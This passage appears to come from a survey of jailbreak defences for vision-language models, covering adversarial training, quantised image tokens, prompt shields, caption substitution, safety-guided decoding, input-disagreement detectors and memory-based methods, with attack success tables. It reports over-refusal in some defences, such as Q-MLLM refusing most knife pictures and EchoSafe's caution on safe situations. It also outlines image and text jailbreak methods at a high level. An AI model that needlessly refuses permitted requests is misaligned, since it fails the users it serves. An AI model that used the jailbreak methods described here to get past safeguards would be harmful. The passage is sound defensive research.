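Comparisons with commercial models are also hard to interpret because those models may be running with filters. Zhang and colleagues report a rate of 0% on MM-SafetyBench for Gemini 1.5 Pro, slightly better than their own models. The LLaVA figures are for a model with no filter, while the Gemini figure is for a commercial service, and an earlier Gemini service had filtered out some of the images when the team was building its dataset. Filters may therefore have contributed to the 0%. The system cards that developers publish with new models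 present the same difficulty when they give a safety rate for image inputs without saying whether filters were running.

### Rewarding safe answers instead of refusals

VLGuard trains a model to refuse harmful requests, so the model must decide which requests are harmful. Many requests don't contain enough information to tell. Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a locked filing cabinet and asks how to open it. The user could be an owner who lost the key or someone trying to steal personnel records, and a model that can only comply fully or refuse has to guess which.

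OpenAI described a different approach in August 2025, when it released GPT-5. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* sets out a form of training based on the safety of the model's output instead of the user's apparent intent. During reinforcement learning, answers that break OpenAI's safety policy incur a penalty that increases with the severity of the violation, while answers that stay within it earn a reward based on how helpful they are. An answer can help directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by explaining the refusal and suggesting a safe alternative.

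In the cabinet example, the model could explain how to order a replacement key from the manufacturer with proof of purchase, or suggest a locksmith. Either answer would help the owner and be of little use to the thief, so the model wouldn't need to tell them apart. If a user disguises a harmful request as an innocent one, the model may fail to detect the disguise and still withhold the dangerous details.

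OpenAI reports that the new training made models safer and more helpful than training on refusals did, especially on requests with both legitimate and harmful uses. It also reports that the remaining failures were less severe. However, OpenAI was judging its own models against its own policy. The training also needs a grader to decide whether each output is safe, which is much the same job an output filter does. If the grader regularly misses a certain kind of harm, the model may learn to produce it.

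This idea applies beyond text, and images supply some of the clearest reasons for it. He and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for directions to the lift and attaches a picture showing flames and smoke. Giving directions could endanger the user, but refusing would leave someone in a burning building without help. The best answer warns against the lift and explains how to get out. He and colleagues use this example to argue for a separate guard, but it supports built-in alignment at least as well, because the model must write the better answer with or without a guard.

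### The objection that training is static

The main technical objection to built-in alignment is that developers train a model on a fixed set of examples, but attackers aren't limited to those examples. The model may learn to recognise the attacks in its training data, or just cues that happen to accompany them, and still fail against a new attack.

There is some evidence that safety training also works on subjects missing from its examples. Zong and colleagues removed all the privacy examples from a 500-image sample of VLGuard and fine-tuned LLaVA on the rest. The attack success rate for harmful images related to privacy still fell to zero. But this was a mild test, because the requests had the same form as those in training.

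Yin and colleagues ran a harder test, attacking the two VLGuard-trained versions of LLaVA with four white-box methods, which optimise an image or a text, and two black-box methods. VLGuard stopped nearly all the black-box attacks. It gave little protection on average against three of the four white-box methods, and two of them succeeded more often on the VLGuard-trained 7-billion-parameter model than on the original. The success rate of ImgJP, which optimises the image, rose from 75% to 88%.

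Yin and colleagues therefore proposed SafeMLLM, which uses adversarial training. The developers generate new attacks during training, aimed at the current version of the model, instead of preparing them all in advance. Each round of training has two steps.

The inner step looks for the perturbation that would do the most damage. The training software keeps the model's weights fixed and places a block of adjustable numbers before a harmful request and another after it. These stand in for a manipulated image and a manipulated text. Over many small steps, the software adjusts the numbers to make the model more likely to begin complying and less likely to refuse:

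$$P^* = \arg\min_{P}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(P;\ \theta)$$

In practice, $P^*$ is only the strongest perturbation that the search finds in a limited number of steps. Working directly on the numbers that enter the language model avoids running the image encoder at every step and allows one search to represent attacks through both images and text.

The outer step keeps $P^*$ fixed and trains the model to refuse despite it. If $x$ is the harmful request, $r$ a refusal and $c$ the opening of a compliant answer, the loss for one request is

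$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{def}} = -\log p_\theta(r \mid x, P^*) - \lambda \log \sigma\big(\log p_\theta(r \mid x, P^*) - \log p_\theta(c \mid x, P^*)\big)$$

The first term is the supervised loss from before, applied to a refusal under attack. The second term, weighted by $\lambda$, compares the refusal with the compliant opening and closely resembles DPO without the frozen copy. The developers add an ordinary supervised loss on harmless questions about images, update the weights, and begin the next round with new requests and a new perturbation. They train the language model and the projector but leave the image encoder unchanged.

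The table gives attack success rates averaged over the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA.

| Attack | Original | VLGuard | SafeMLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImgJP (white-box, image) | 67.0% | 62.0% | 3.0% |
| VAA (white-box, image) | 48.8% | 8.8% | 0.0% |
| GCG (white-box, text) | 63.0% | 52.5% | 0.0% |
| AutoDAN (white-box, text) | 82.5% | 71.0% | 0.5% |
| FigStep (black-box, image and text) | 43.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
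| MM-SafetyBench (black-box, image and text) | 25.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The results on four other models were similar. Across all six, the highest average rate for any attack was 1.5%. This is a strong reply to the objection because Yin and colleagues assumed that the attacker had the trained model's weights, and they never used these attacks in training. The training worked against optimised images even though its inner step never altered an actual image.

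Yin and colleagues also tested what each part of the method contributes. Without the terms that compare refusals with compliant openings, ImgJP succeeded 23% of the time on the 13-billion-parameter version of MiniGPT-v4, another open VLM. With the full method, it never succeeded. Without the loss on harmless questions, the model's helpfulness score fell from 6.8 to 2.1 out of 10 because it refused so many of those questions.

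The reply is limited by small tests, which used 100 requests each for ImgJP, GCG and AutoDAN and only 40 for VAA. Even zero successes in 100 attempts are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3%. The attacks were also existing methods that were not designed to defeat this kind of training. Adversarial training searches for attacks instead of using a fixed list, but it covers only the kinds of perturbation that the developers allow. Yin and colleagues note that SafeMLLM may not protect against attacks through audio or video.

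### Making image representations harder to manipulate

Another approach is to change the model's architecture so that small manipulations of an image have less effect. Text tokens come from a fixed vocabulary, but the numbers that represent an image can vary continuously. An attacker with the weights can therefore use the model's gradients, which indicate how its output responds to small changes in the image, to adjust the image in tiny steps.

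Zhao, Li and colleagues, in *Q-MLLM*, presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, give images something like a fixed vocabulary. After the projector has converted each image patch into a list of numbers $H^j$, their model replaces the list with the nearest entry in a codebook, a set of 16,000 lists learned in training:

$$\tilde{H}^j = e_{k_j}, \qquad k_j = \arg\min_i \left\lVert H^j - e_i \right\rVert_2^2$$

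where $e_i$ is the $i$-th entry. This is called vector quantisation. In a toy version with single numbers and a codebook containing only 0 and 1, a patch with the value 0.2 becomes 0. If an attacker shifts it to 0.3, it still becomes 0, so the language model receives exactly the same input. Only a shift past 0.5 has any effect. The replacement step also blocks the gradients that would tell the attacker which way to go.

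A second codebook, with 128 entries, represents the image as a whole. After training, the researchers ran a small set of labelled images through the model and recorded which entry it assigned to each one. They marked an entry as harmful if more than 60% of its images belonged to one harmful category. If the finished model assigns a new image to a harmful entry, it rejects the image before writing an answer. This is effectively an image classifier, but it's part of the model and uses numbers that the model has already computed.

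Zhao and colleagues built a 7-billion-parameter model this way, following the design of LLaVA. In their jailbreak tests, attacks on it succeeded 1.6% of the time on average, compared with 50.5% for LLaVA and 8.3% for LLaVA with the output filter MLLM-Protector. The ImgJP attack never succeeded, even with no limit on how much the attacker could change the image. The success rates on FigStep and MM-SafetyBench, which don't depend on tiny adjustments to the image, were 3.4% and 3.5%.

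The team also showed the models images it considered harmful and asked for a description. Q-MLLM refused in 75.9% of cases and LLaVA in 1.0%. The false-positive rate was 3.6%, but it covers only images labelled neutral, and the harmful categories included alcohol, cigarettes and knives. Q-MLLM refused to describe 83.1% of the pictures of knives, and many operators would regard refusing to describe a kitchen knife as a mistake.

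Results on ordinary tasks were mixed. Q-MLLM answered 66.2% of the image questions in ScienceQA correctly, compared with 61.2% for LLaVA. On POPE, which tests whether a model reports objects that aren't in the picture, Q-MLLM's average F1 score was 78.9%, compared with 83.3% for LLaVA. The two are built on different language models, so quantisation may not be responsible for either difference. Quantisation increased the average time per answer only slightly, from 1.13 to 1.18 seconds.

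Developers can't apply the method to a finished VLM in an hour, as they can with VLGuard, because the language model has to learn to work with the quantised images. The method also can't supply safe behaviour that the language model lacks. In the one VAA attack that succeeded, the request was for a racist message, and the model complied even without an image. Zhao and colleagues fixed this with a targeted edit to the weights. They acknowledge that they can't guarantee protection against attackers who search without gradients, whom blocked gradients wouldn't hinder.

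## The case for defences that adjust while the model runs

Advocates of dynamic defences share the objection that safety training is fixed while attacks keep changing. They add that an output filter is easier to update but can act only once there is some output to check. They therefore want the system to respond to each request as it arrives. If a picture and a question look dangerous, the system can change the prompt, the image or the model's choice of words; otherwise, the model can work as usual. Most of these defences need no retraining, so an operator can add one to a model already in use.

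Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *IMMUNE*, build their argument on the order of moves. An attacker can search for a prompt that defeats a finished model's training, but a defence that acts at run time responds after the attacker has settled on a prompt. Suppose there are two kinds of attack and two possible responses, each of which stops only one kind. A defender who must choose a response in advance will lose to the other attack, while a defender who can see the attack first will always choose correctly. More generally, if $F(d, a)$ is how safe the outcome is when response $d$ meets attack $a$, then

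$$\max_d \min_a F(d,a) \;\le\; \min_a \max_d F(d,a)$$

The defender chooses first on the left and second on the right. The advantage of choosing second depends on whether the defender can tell the attacks apart. The rule for choosing a response is also fixed in advance, so an attacker who knows the rule might plan around it.

Some evidence suggests that fixed training can make a model react the same way to very different requests. *Evolving Contextual Safety in Multi-Modal Large Language Models via Inference-Time Self-Reflective Memory* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark, MM-SafetyBench++, that pairs each harmful request with a harmless one on the same subject. In one pair, the harmful request is for tips on evading taxes and the harmless one is for tips on reducing them legally. After post-hoc fine-tuning on VLGuard, LLaVA refused every harmful request but answered at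 most 3.1% of the harmless ones in any category. This loss is far greater than the one Zong and colleagues found with harmless text questions that sound dangerous, so the size of the problem depends heavily on the test.

Researchers have tested dynamic defences mostly on fixed sets of attacks that were not adapted to the defence being tested. Such tests can't show whether a defence keeps up with changing attacks, which is the main advantage its advocates claim.

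### Changing the prompt

The easiest thing to change is the text that goes into the model. *AdaShield* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) adds to this text to defend against attacks that put harmful content into the image. The simpler version, AdaShield-S, always places the same hand-written instruction before the user's text, telling the model to check the image and the question for danger, refuse if there is any, and otherwise answer normally.

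The adaptive version, AdaShield-A, chooses among several instructions. *MTMCS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of safety in longer conversations, describes the procedure:

1. Before the defence goes into use, a second language model repeatedly rewrites the hand-written instruction, working from a small set of malicious examples. The result is a pool of instructions that emphasise different kinds of attack.
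2. When a request arrives, the software measures its similarity to the entries in the pool and picks a suitable instruction.
3. The software places this instruction before the user's text. If the similarity is below a threshold, it can leave the request unchanged.

Neither AdaShield-S nor AdaShield-A needs the model's weights, so anyone who can edit the prompt can use either. *MMJ-Bench* (2024), a comparison of jailbreaks and defences, tested both on MM-SafetyBench with six VLMs. The average attack success rate was about 22% with no defence, 3.5% with AdaShield-S and 2.0% with AdaShield-A.

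Studies disagree about how AdaShield affects ordinary use. Wang and colleagues report no loss of general ability on standard tasks, but Ghosal and colleagues found that AdaShield lowered the average score on MM-Vet, a varied test of questions about images, from 34.1 to 27.3. LLaVA-NeXT answered nearly all the harmless requests in MM-SafetyBench++ without AdaShield, but only 11% to 29% with it, depending on the category. The version that Ghosal and colleagues describe applies one fixed instruction to every request, including harmless ones, which may explain part of the disagreement.

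In *SHIELD*, Ren, Dras and Naseem (2025) tried to make the added instructions more specific. They reasoned that a request for help with terrorism calls for a refusal, whereas a request connected with harassment might be usefully answered by explaining why harassment does harm. A separate classifier first assigns the picture and text to one or more of 45 categories. Each category has a list of what the model should and shouldn't do, and an action: block, reframe or forward. If several categories apply, the software uses the strictest action. It then combines the guidance, the action and the user's request into one prompt.

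For example, if someone uploads a screenshot of a login page and asks how to break in, the guidance for hacking would forbid attack code but permit general security advice. Any model that can classify pictures and text can sort requests into categories such as hacking. Ren and colleagues used GPT-5-mini and a small Google model for this.

The researchers tested five vision-language models on 100 harmful requests from each of five collections. They distinguished harmful answers from "non-following" ones, which neither refuse nor make sense as a reply.

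| Model | Harmful answers, before → after | Non-following answers, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 68% → 56% | 17% → 16% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 71% → 52% | 9% → 9% |
| Qwen2 | 57% → 60% | 12% → 5% |
| Qwen2.5 | 63% → 61% | 12% → 5% |
| Llama 3.2 | 6% → 12% | 73% → 36% |

The share of harmful answers rose for two of the five models, although Ren and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent. Llama 3.2's refusal rate did rise from 21% to 52%, mainly because it gave fewer meaningless answers.

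The modest results may be partly because SHIELD's "block" is only an instruction to the VLM, which still receives the request and may ignore the instruction. LLaVA-1.5's rate of harmful answers fell from 37% to zero on the plainly worded requests in AdvBench, but only from 66% to 62% on the image-based attacks in FigStep. The tailored guidance was also not clearly better than general rules. LLaVA-1.5 gave harmful answers 54% of the time with general rules, 71% with category-specific rules and 56% with category-specific rules plus an action. All five collections contain only harmful requests, so these rates don't show how often SHIELD would stop a harmless one.

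### Replacing the image with a caption

ECSO takes advantage of the fact that many VLMs grew out of language models with safety training on text. If such a model fails to recognise a danger in a picture, it may still recognise the same danger in words. Yeon, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Multimodal AI through Internal Information Decomposition*, set out the version they tested in four steps:

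1. The VLM answers the question about the image in the usual way.
2. The software asks the same VLM whether that answer is harmful.
3. If the VLM says yes, the software asks it to describe the image.
4. The VLM answers the original question again, this time with the description in place of the image and a reminder to answer harmlessly.

Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a handwritten request for help tricking an elderly neighbour out of her savings, and types "Please do what this says". If the first answer is harmful and the model flags it as harmful, the model runs again and receives the handwritten request as text. It may then refuse, as it would have if the user had typed the request.

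ECSO only requires running the model several times. It also does not affect most ordinary requests, because steps 3 and 4 happen only after a suspicious first answer. When they happen, the caption may omit details the user needs, such as the small print on a medicine bottle.

In tests on LLaVA-1.5 with requests from MM-SafetyBench, Yeon and colleagues found that ECSO cut the success rate of the FigStep attack from 84.0% to 9.8%. For an attack that optimises the pixels of an image, the rate fell from 51.0% to 6.7%. ECSO had almost no effect on three attacks that use only text, with the success rate of one going from 58.4% to 57.1%. One would expect this pattern if ECSO's protection comes mainly from removing the image.

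Results on other sets of images are less encouraging. Zhang, He and colleagues tested ECSO with LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL on the original MM-SafetyBench. When the images contained harmful text, ECSO lowered LLaVA's attack success rate from 66.1% to 16.1%, but Qwen's only from 25.1% to 21.3%. With generated pictures that contained no text, LLaVA's rate rose slightly, from 20.8% to 23.4%. ECSO can't help if the model wrongly judges its first answer to be harmless, and a caption of an innocent-looking picture may contain nothing that triggers the safety training the model received on text.

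The models lost little of their ordinary ability in both studies. In the tests by Yeon and colleagues, LLaVA's accuracy on VQAv2, a standard set of questions about photographs, fell from 79.4% to 76.5%. On three other question-answering tests, Zhang, He and colleagues measured changes of less than 0.2 percentage points for LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL. The largest fall for LLaVA-NeXT was 2.1 points.

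### Changing the choice of words

A defence can also adjust the probabilities of the possible next tokens before the software picks one. CoCA, short for constitutional calibration, starts from the observation that a safety instruction often moves the probabilities in the right direction but not far enough. It therefore runs the model with and without the instruction and exaggerates the difference. If $p(w)$ is the probability of token $w$ without the instruction and $p_s(w)$ is its probability with it, the adjusted probability is

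$$p'(w) \propto p(w)\left(\frac{p_s(w)}{p(w)}\right)^{\gamma}$$

where the sign $\propto$ means that the software rescales the results to add up to 1. If $\gamma$ is 1, the result is the same as simply adding the instruction. A larger $\gamma$ strengthens the instruction's effect.

Immune, the method of Ghosal and colleagues, gets its guidance from a separate reward model, which scores how safe an answer is. For each candidate token $z$, the software estimates $Q(s, z)$, the average safety score of the answers the model might give if it continued with that token. Here $s$ is the request and the answer so far. The new probability is

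$$\pi^*(z \mid s) = \frac{\pi(z \mid s)}{Z}\,\exp\left(\frac{Q(s,z)}{\alpha}\right)$$

where $\pi$ is the model's original probability and $Z$ makes the new ones add up to 1. The constant $\alpha$ sets the balance between safety and the original model, with smaller values giving more weight to safety. The software repeats this for every token of the answer. To save computation, it considers only ten candidates each time.

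Suppose a user uploads a picture of a bank's letterhead and asks for a letter that will trick customers into revealing their passwords, and only three tokens are possible. "Dear" would begin the letter, "Sorry" would begin a refusal, and "This" could lead to either. The table uses $\gamma = 3$ and $\alpha = 1$.

| Token | Original | With safety instruction | After CoCA | Immune's safety score $Q$ | After Immune |
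|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dear | 60% | 45% | 12% | −2 | 7% |
| This | 30% | 30% | 14% | 0 | 27% |
| Sorry | 10% | 25% | 74% | 2 | 66% |

The instruction multiplies the probability of "Sorry" by 2.5. CoCA cubes that factor to get 15.6, multiplies the original 0.10 by the result, and divides by the total for all three tokens. Immune multiplies the original 0.10 by $e^2$, or about 7.4, and rescales in the same way. If the user had asked for an ordinary letter about new opening hours, all three tokens would have led to safe answers with similar scores. Immune's factors would then have nearly cancelled out, leaving the original probabilities almost unchanged.

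Both methods need token probabilities and control over how the software picks tokens, so they suit operators who run the model themselves. CoCA also runs the model twice for each token, which roughly doubled the time per answer on LLaVA in tests by Ghosal and colleagues. Immune needs a second model to supply the scores, and the same researchers used one with 8 billion parameters.

They tested both on JailbreakV-28K, which combines text jailbreaks with various images. They generated three answers for each request and counted the attack as successful if any was harmful.

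| Model | No defence | CoCA | Immune |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 56.4% | 39.9% | 2.1% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 60.3% | 51.4% | 2.5% |
| MiniGPT-4, 7 billion parameters | 67.2% | 29.7% | 18.3% |
| MiniGPT-4, 13 billion parameters | 70.6% | 33.2% | 32.9% |
| Qwen-VL | 23.0% | 15.7% | 8.6% |

Immune worked much better on LLaVA than on the larger MiniGPT-4, where it was no better than CoCA. Against images optimised with no limit on the changes, it reduced the attack success rate on LLaVA-1.6 from 64.8% to 16.0%. CoCA sometimes made attacks more successful. On FigStep, for example, it raised Qwen-VL's attack success rate from 24.0% to 43.9%. These figures for CoCA come from the developers of a competing method, although they ran all the defences on the same data. The average score on MM-Vet fell from 34.1 to 33.8 with Immune and to 31.3 with CoCA.

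Ghosal and colleagues also compared adjusting a model during training with adjusting it at run time. They took a version of Qwen-VL that other researchers had trained with DPO on preferences about helpfulness, accuracy and ethics. Its attack success rate on JailbreakV-28K was 18.1%. They then extracted the reward implied by that training and used it to guide the original Qwen-VL's choice of tokens. The attack success rate was 15.3% with one way of estimating $Q$ and 12.1% with another. The same preferences gave more protection when used to guide each answer than when used only to train the model. The difference is moderate, and it comes from one model and one set of attacks.

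### What Immune's guarantee covers

Ghosal and colleagues also prove a bound on the average safety that Immune can lose to an attacker. In their notation, $R(x, y)$ is the reward model's score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and it never exceeds $R_{\max}$. Ordinary prompts follow a distribution $p_0$, and the attacker's prompts follow $p_{\text{adv}}$. There are three ways of answering: the trained model's own, $\rho_{\text{safe}}$; Immune's, $\rho_{\text{dec}}$; and the way that earns the best possible safety score, $\rho_*$. The bound applies to the gap between the best score on ordinary prompts and Immune's score on the attacker's prompts:

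$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_0,\ y \sim \rho_*}[R(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{adv}},\ y \sim \rho_{\text{dec}}}[R(x,y)]$$

$$\Delta \;\le\; R_{\max}\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(p_0 \,\|\, p_{\text{adv}})} + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\rho_* \,\|\, \rho_{\text{safe}})$$

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ.

The first term depends on how unusual the attacker's prompts are, and Immune does not affect it. Suppose safety scores run from 0 to 10. If the divergence is 0.04, the first term is 2, so attacks of this kind can lower the score by at most 2 points plus the second term. If the divergence is 1, the first term is 10 and the bound is uninformative, because the gap can never be larger than 10 anyway. The divergence is infinite for an attacker who sends the same optimised prompt every time.

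The second term is small if $\alpha$ is small or if the trained model already behaves almost as safely as possible. Ghosal and colleagues expect the second condition to hold for most current models because of their safety training. But the proof requires it to hold on the attacker's prompts, and the trained model does not behave safely on those prompts when a jailbreak succeeds.

The guarantee rests on several assumptions:

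- The attacker starts from a given harmful request and balances two aims, low safety scores and prompts that stay close to ordinary ones. Ghosal and colleagues say that the result is conditional on a structure like this.
- The scores have an upper limit. The proof also needs a lower limit, such as zero, which the theorem leaves unstated.
- Immune finds the exact best balance over whole answers. The working version instead estimates the scores and considers ten tokens at a time.

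Even when all of this holds, the theorem is about an average score, so it doesn't rule out individual harmful answers. The score also comes from the reward model, which Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge is imperfect and open to attack. If the reward model gives a harmful answer a high score, that answer counts as safe under the guarantee. Their experiments don't rely on the theorem's assumptions, but the researchers note that they have not tested Immune against attackers who know about it.

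### Running several altered copies

Some attacks fail if the input changes even slightly, and JailGuard uses this fragility to detect them. It makes several slightly altered copies of the request, runs the model on each and measures how much the answers differ. If a user asks what is wrong with a bicycle in a photograph, small changes to the picture should hardly affect the answer. If an attack depends on precise pixel values, the model may comply with some copies and refuse others, and JailGuard treats this disagreement as a warning sign. It needs access only to the model's inputs and outputs, but every extra copy requires another run. Answers may also vary for harmless requests that have many good answers, such as "write a poem about this beach".

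Randomised embedding smoothing and token aggregation (RESTA) is designed to remove an attack's effect rather than detect the attack. It adds random noise to the input's embeddings to make several noisy versions, then combines the model's predictions from these versions to choose each next token. The operator therefore needs to be able to change the embeddings, which usually means running the model from its weights.

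A simplified calculation shows when combining copies helps. Suppose nine noisy copies vote on whether to comply, and the votes are independent. If the attack survives the noise in 30% of copies, it wins a majority only about 10% of the time. If it survives in 70% of copies, it wins about 90% of the time. Smoothing therefore helps against fragile attacks, but not when the model reliably complies with a harmful request. Stronger noise breaks more attacks but also destroys more of the information the model needs for a good answer.

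### Checking how picture and text combine

In some attacks, neither the picture nor the text looks harmful alone. FlowGuard, which Yeon and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in July 2026, looks for signs of trouble in how the model combines the two. It runs the VLM three times before the real answer: once with only the text, once with the image and a neutral request such as "Describe this image", and once with the image and the user's text together. Each run gives a distribution over the first token of an answer. Calling these $P_t$, $P_v$ and $P_{mm}$, the software computes four numbers:

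$$U_v = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{mm} \,\|\, P_t), \qquad U_t = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{mm} \,\|\, P_v)$$

$$R = 1 - \mathrm{JSD}(P_t \,\|\, P_v), \qquad S = \frac{H(P_t) + H(P_v)}{2} - H(P_{mm})$$

The first two use the Kullback–Leibler divergence again and are large when the combined prediction is far from the text-only or the image-only one. $R$ measures how well the two separate predictions agree, using a symmetric measure of distance between 0 and 1. $H$ is entropy, the amount of uncertainty in a prediction, so $S$ measures how much uncertainty disappears when the model has both sources.

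Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a dog and asks for its breed. The question alone has many plausible answers, so the entropy might be 5 bits. The image with the neutral request might give 3 bits, and the image with the user's question 1 bit. The first two values average 4, so $S$ is $4 - 1 = 3$, a sign that the picture and text fit together. Yeon and colleagues found that $S$ tends to be positive for ordinary requests and can turn negative under attack.

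The last component is an isolation forest, an algorithm that makes random cuts through a set of data and counts how many it takes to separate one point from the rest. Unusual points take fewer cuts. Yeon and colleagues trained it on 10,000 ordinary questions about photographs and no attacks. If a new request looks too unusual, the system refuses before the model writes anything.

Training a detector only on ordinary data fits the argument that attacks change too fast for a fixed set of examples to cover them. When Yeon and colleagues instead trained a classifier on attacks from MM-SafetyBench, using the same four numbers, it scored 0.982 on that benchmark, meaning it had a 98.2% chance of rating a random attack as more suspicious than a random harmless request. On another benchmark, VLSafe, its score fell to 0.612, not much better than guessing. The isolation forest, trained only on ordinary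 data, scored 0.915 on MM-SafetyBench and 0.878 on VLSafe.

On LLaVA-1.5 with requests from MM-SafetyBench, FlowGuard reduced the success rate of the FigStep attack from 84.0% to 7.2%. For an attack that optimises image and text jointly, the rate fell from 96.0% to 8.7%. Attacks through text alone were harder to detect, and one still succeeded 14.2% of the time. FlowGuard flagged 2.4% of harmless requests. Accuracy on VQAv2 fell from 79.4% to 77.1%, and on MOSSBench, a set of harmless requests that models often refuse, it fell from 82.1% to 79.5%.

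FlowGuard needs the probabilities of the first token, but not the model's weights or internal activations. Some commercial services reveal these probabilities for only the most likely tokens. When FlowGuard used that limited information from GPT-4.1-mini, the average attack success rate was 10.4%. Yeon and colleagues also tested FlowGuard against attackers who tried to imitate ordinary requests, a test few developers of these defences have run.

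A detector of this kind flags unusual requests, which aren't always harmful. The ordinary examples were short questions about photographs. A request for a full harmonic analysis of an uploaded page of sheet music is very different, and the tests don't show how often FlowGuard would block requests like that.

### Learning from earlier requests

The defences so far treat each request separately. Zhang, He and colleagues wanted a system that improves with use, so they gave the model a memory. Their method, EchoSafe, handles each request in four steps:

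1. The software turns the text and the image into a list of numbers and looks for earlier requests with similar lists.
2. It adds the lessons stored with the most similar ones to the prompt.
3. The VLM answers.
4. The VLM then reviews the request and its own answer and writes a short general lesson about safety, which the software stores for later.

After a request for help evading tax, for example, the lesson might be to explain legal ways of saving tax but not how to hide income. If the next user asks about pension contributions, the lesson steers the model towards helping. EchoSafe stores lessons instead of full answers because an unsafe answer in memory could lead to more unsafe answers. It doesn't change the model's weights, and the operator needs only a separate model for measuring similarity and control over the prompt.

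Zhang, He and colleagues tested EchoSafe on three open VLMs. For MM-SafetyBench++ they combined the share of harmful requests refused, $a$, and the share of harmless requests answered, $b$, into one score, $2ab/(a+b)$, which is high only if both are high. Qwen2.5-VL's average score over six categories was about 34% without a defence, 71% with AdaShield and 88% with EchoSafe. On the original MM-SafetyBench, the attack success rate with generated images fell from 22.7% to 0.04%. Ordinary abilities hardly changed, with accuracy on TextVQA, which asks about text in pictures, falling from 77.7% to 77.0%.

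On a different benchmark, MSSBench, EchoSafe made Qwen2.5-VL better at handling unsafe situations but needlessly cautious in many safe ones. In the conversational part, which tests whether a model adapts to the situation in a picture, the model handled 82.2% of unsafe situations correctly, up from 14.2%, but its score on safe situations fell from 96.7% to 66.2%. In the part about physical tasks, its score on safe situations fell from 100% to 39.2%.

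The set-up of the main tests also favoured the memory. It started empty for each category of harm and then filled with requests from that category, so the most similar earlier case was usually relevant. Zhang, He and colleagues report further gains when they let the memory grow across categories. In a real service, however, harmful requests would be scattered among a great many ordinary ones. Nothing outside the system confirms that its answers are right, so if the model misjudges a request, it may store the wrong lesson and apply it to the next similar one.

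## Why adding images weakens alignment learned on text

Developers usually build a vision-language model on a language model that has already learned to refuse harmful requests. If those refusals carried over to images, developers could do the safety work once, in text, and add the image encoder afterwards. Some earlier results cast doubt on whether refusals carry over. LLaVA remained vulnerable to most FigStep attempts despite text-only safety examples, and ECSO made it much safer against them by replacing the image with a text description.

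Researchers disagree about why adding images weakens alignment learned on text. Some think an image moves the model's internal state away from the region where it learned to refuse. Others think researchers have misjudged what the models learned because the tests and training data were flawed.

### Moving the internal state back

Even a blank picture can make a model less safe. In *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024) gave LLaVA harmful written requests from VLSafe, a dataset whose text makes sense without the pictures. They presented each request in five forms and had a language model judge the answers.

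| What came with the request | Unsafe answers, LLaVA 7B | Unsafe answers, LLaVA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| The original image | 61.5% | 31.8% |
| A blank image | 56.9% | 38.5% |
| The image covered in noise | 57.2% | 32.9% |
| A written caption, no image | 5.5% | 1.3% |
| Nothing | 1.9% | 0.7% |

Adding a picture made a large difference to how often the models gave unsafe answers, almost regardless of what the picture showed. The gap was smaller on a second collection, made up of text jailbreaks, where the 7-billion-parameter model gave unsafe answers 21.5% of the time with an image and 12.7% with the text alone.

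Liu, Shang and colleagues suspected that alignment weakens because of the modality gap, the separation between images and text in the model's internal space. The gap arises because developers train the image encoder and the language model separately, and the safety training covered only the text region. To check, the researchers recorded the model's internal state at the last token of each request and plotted the states in two dimensions. Requests with images formed one group and requests without them formed another.

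That alone doesn't show that the shift causes unsafe answers, since a model ought to represent a request with a picture differently. The researchers therefore tried to undo the shift, with a method called cross-modality representation manipulation (CMRM):

$$h^* = h_o + \alpha\,(h_t - h_c)$$

Here $h_o$ is the state for the request with its real image, $h_t$ the state for the text alone, and $h_c$ the state for the text with a meaningless image. The difference $h_t - h_c$ estimates how to reverse the effect of having any image, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose each state were a single number, with 2 for the text alone, 7 with a blank image and 8 with a photograph of a dog. With $\alpha = 1$, the corrected state is $8 + (2 - 7) = 3$. This is close to the text-only value but keeps the difference of 1 between the photograph and the blank image.

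A separate correction for each request reduced the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA's rate of unsafe answers on VLSafe from 61.5% to 3.2%, close to the text-only level. Accuracy on ScienceQA fell only from 68.0% to 66.1%. LLaVA had apparently kept its ability to refuse, but the image had interfered with it. However, VLSafe's requests state the harm in the text, so the result provides little evidence about dangers that appear only in a picture.

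### Narrowing the gap during training

If distance from text weakens refusals, models with a larger modality gap should be less safe. *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap* (Yang, Stice and colleagues, 2025) measured the gap in five open models by comparing the distributions of image and text tokens at every layer. The size of the gap had a correlation of 0.71 with the rate of unsafe answers. The correlation was 0.78 for the gap measured right after pretraining, before the models had learned to follow instructions. With only five models, though, a correlation as strong as 0.71 would appear nearly one time in five even if the gap and unsafe answers were unrelated.

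It is more informative to shrink the gap and see what happens. Yang and colleagues added a penalty to the stage in which developers train only the projector, on pictures with captions. They call the method ReGap:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pre}} + \alpha \cdot \frac{1}{mn}\sum_{a=1}^{m}\sum_{b=1}^{n}\left\lVert f_a^v - f_b^t\right\rVert_2^2$$

The first term is the ordinary loss for predicting the caption. The second is the average squared distance between the $m$ image tokens $f^v$ and the $n$ text tokens $f^t$, and $\alpha$ keeps this term from dominating the first. ReGap needs no safety examples. In the original LLaVA, the distances between image and text tokens were more than 30 times those between text tokens. ReGap considerably reduced the distances between image and text tokens.

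The table shows the share of unsafe answers from Vicuna (the language model inside LLaVA) and from LLaVA with and without ReGap. HADES is a collection of harmful written requests with matching images.

| Test | Vicuna, text only | LLaVA | LLaVA with ReGap |
|---|---|---|---|
| HADES, photographs found online | 26.1% | 68.3% | 52.0% |
| HADES, images optimised to attack the model | 26.1% | 59.1% | 48.0% |
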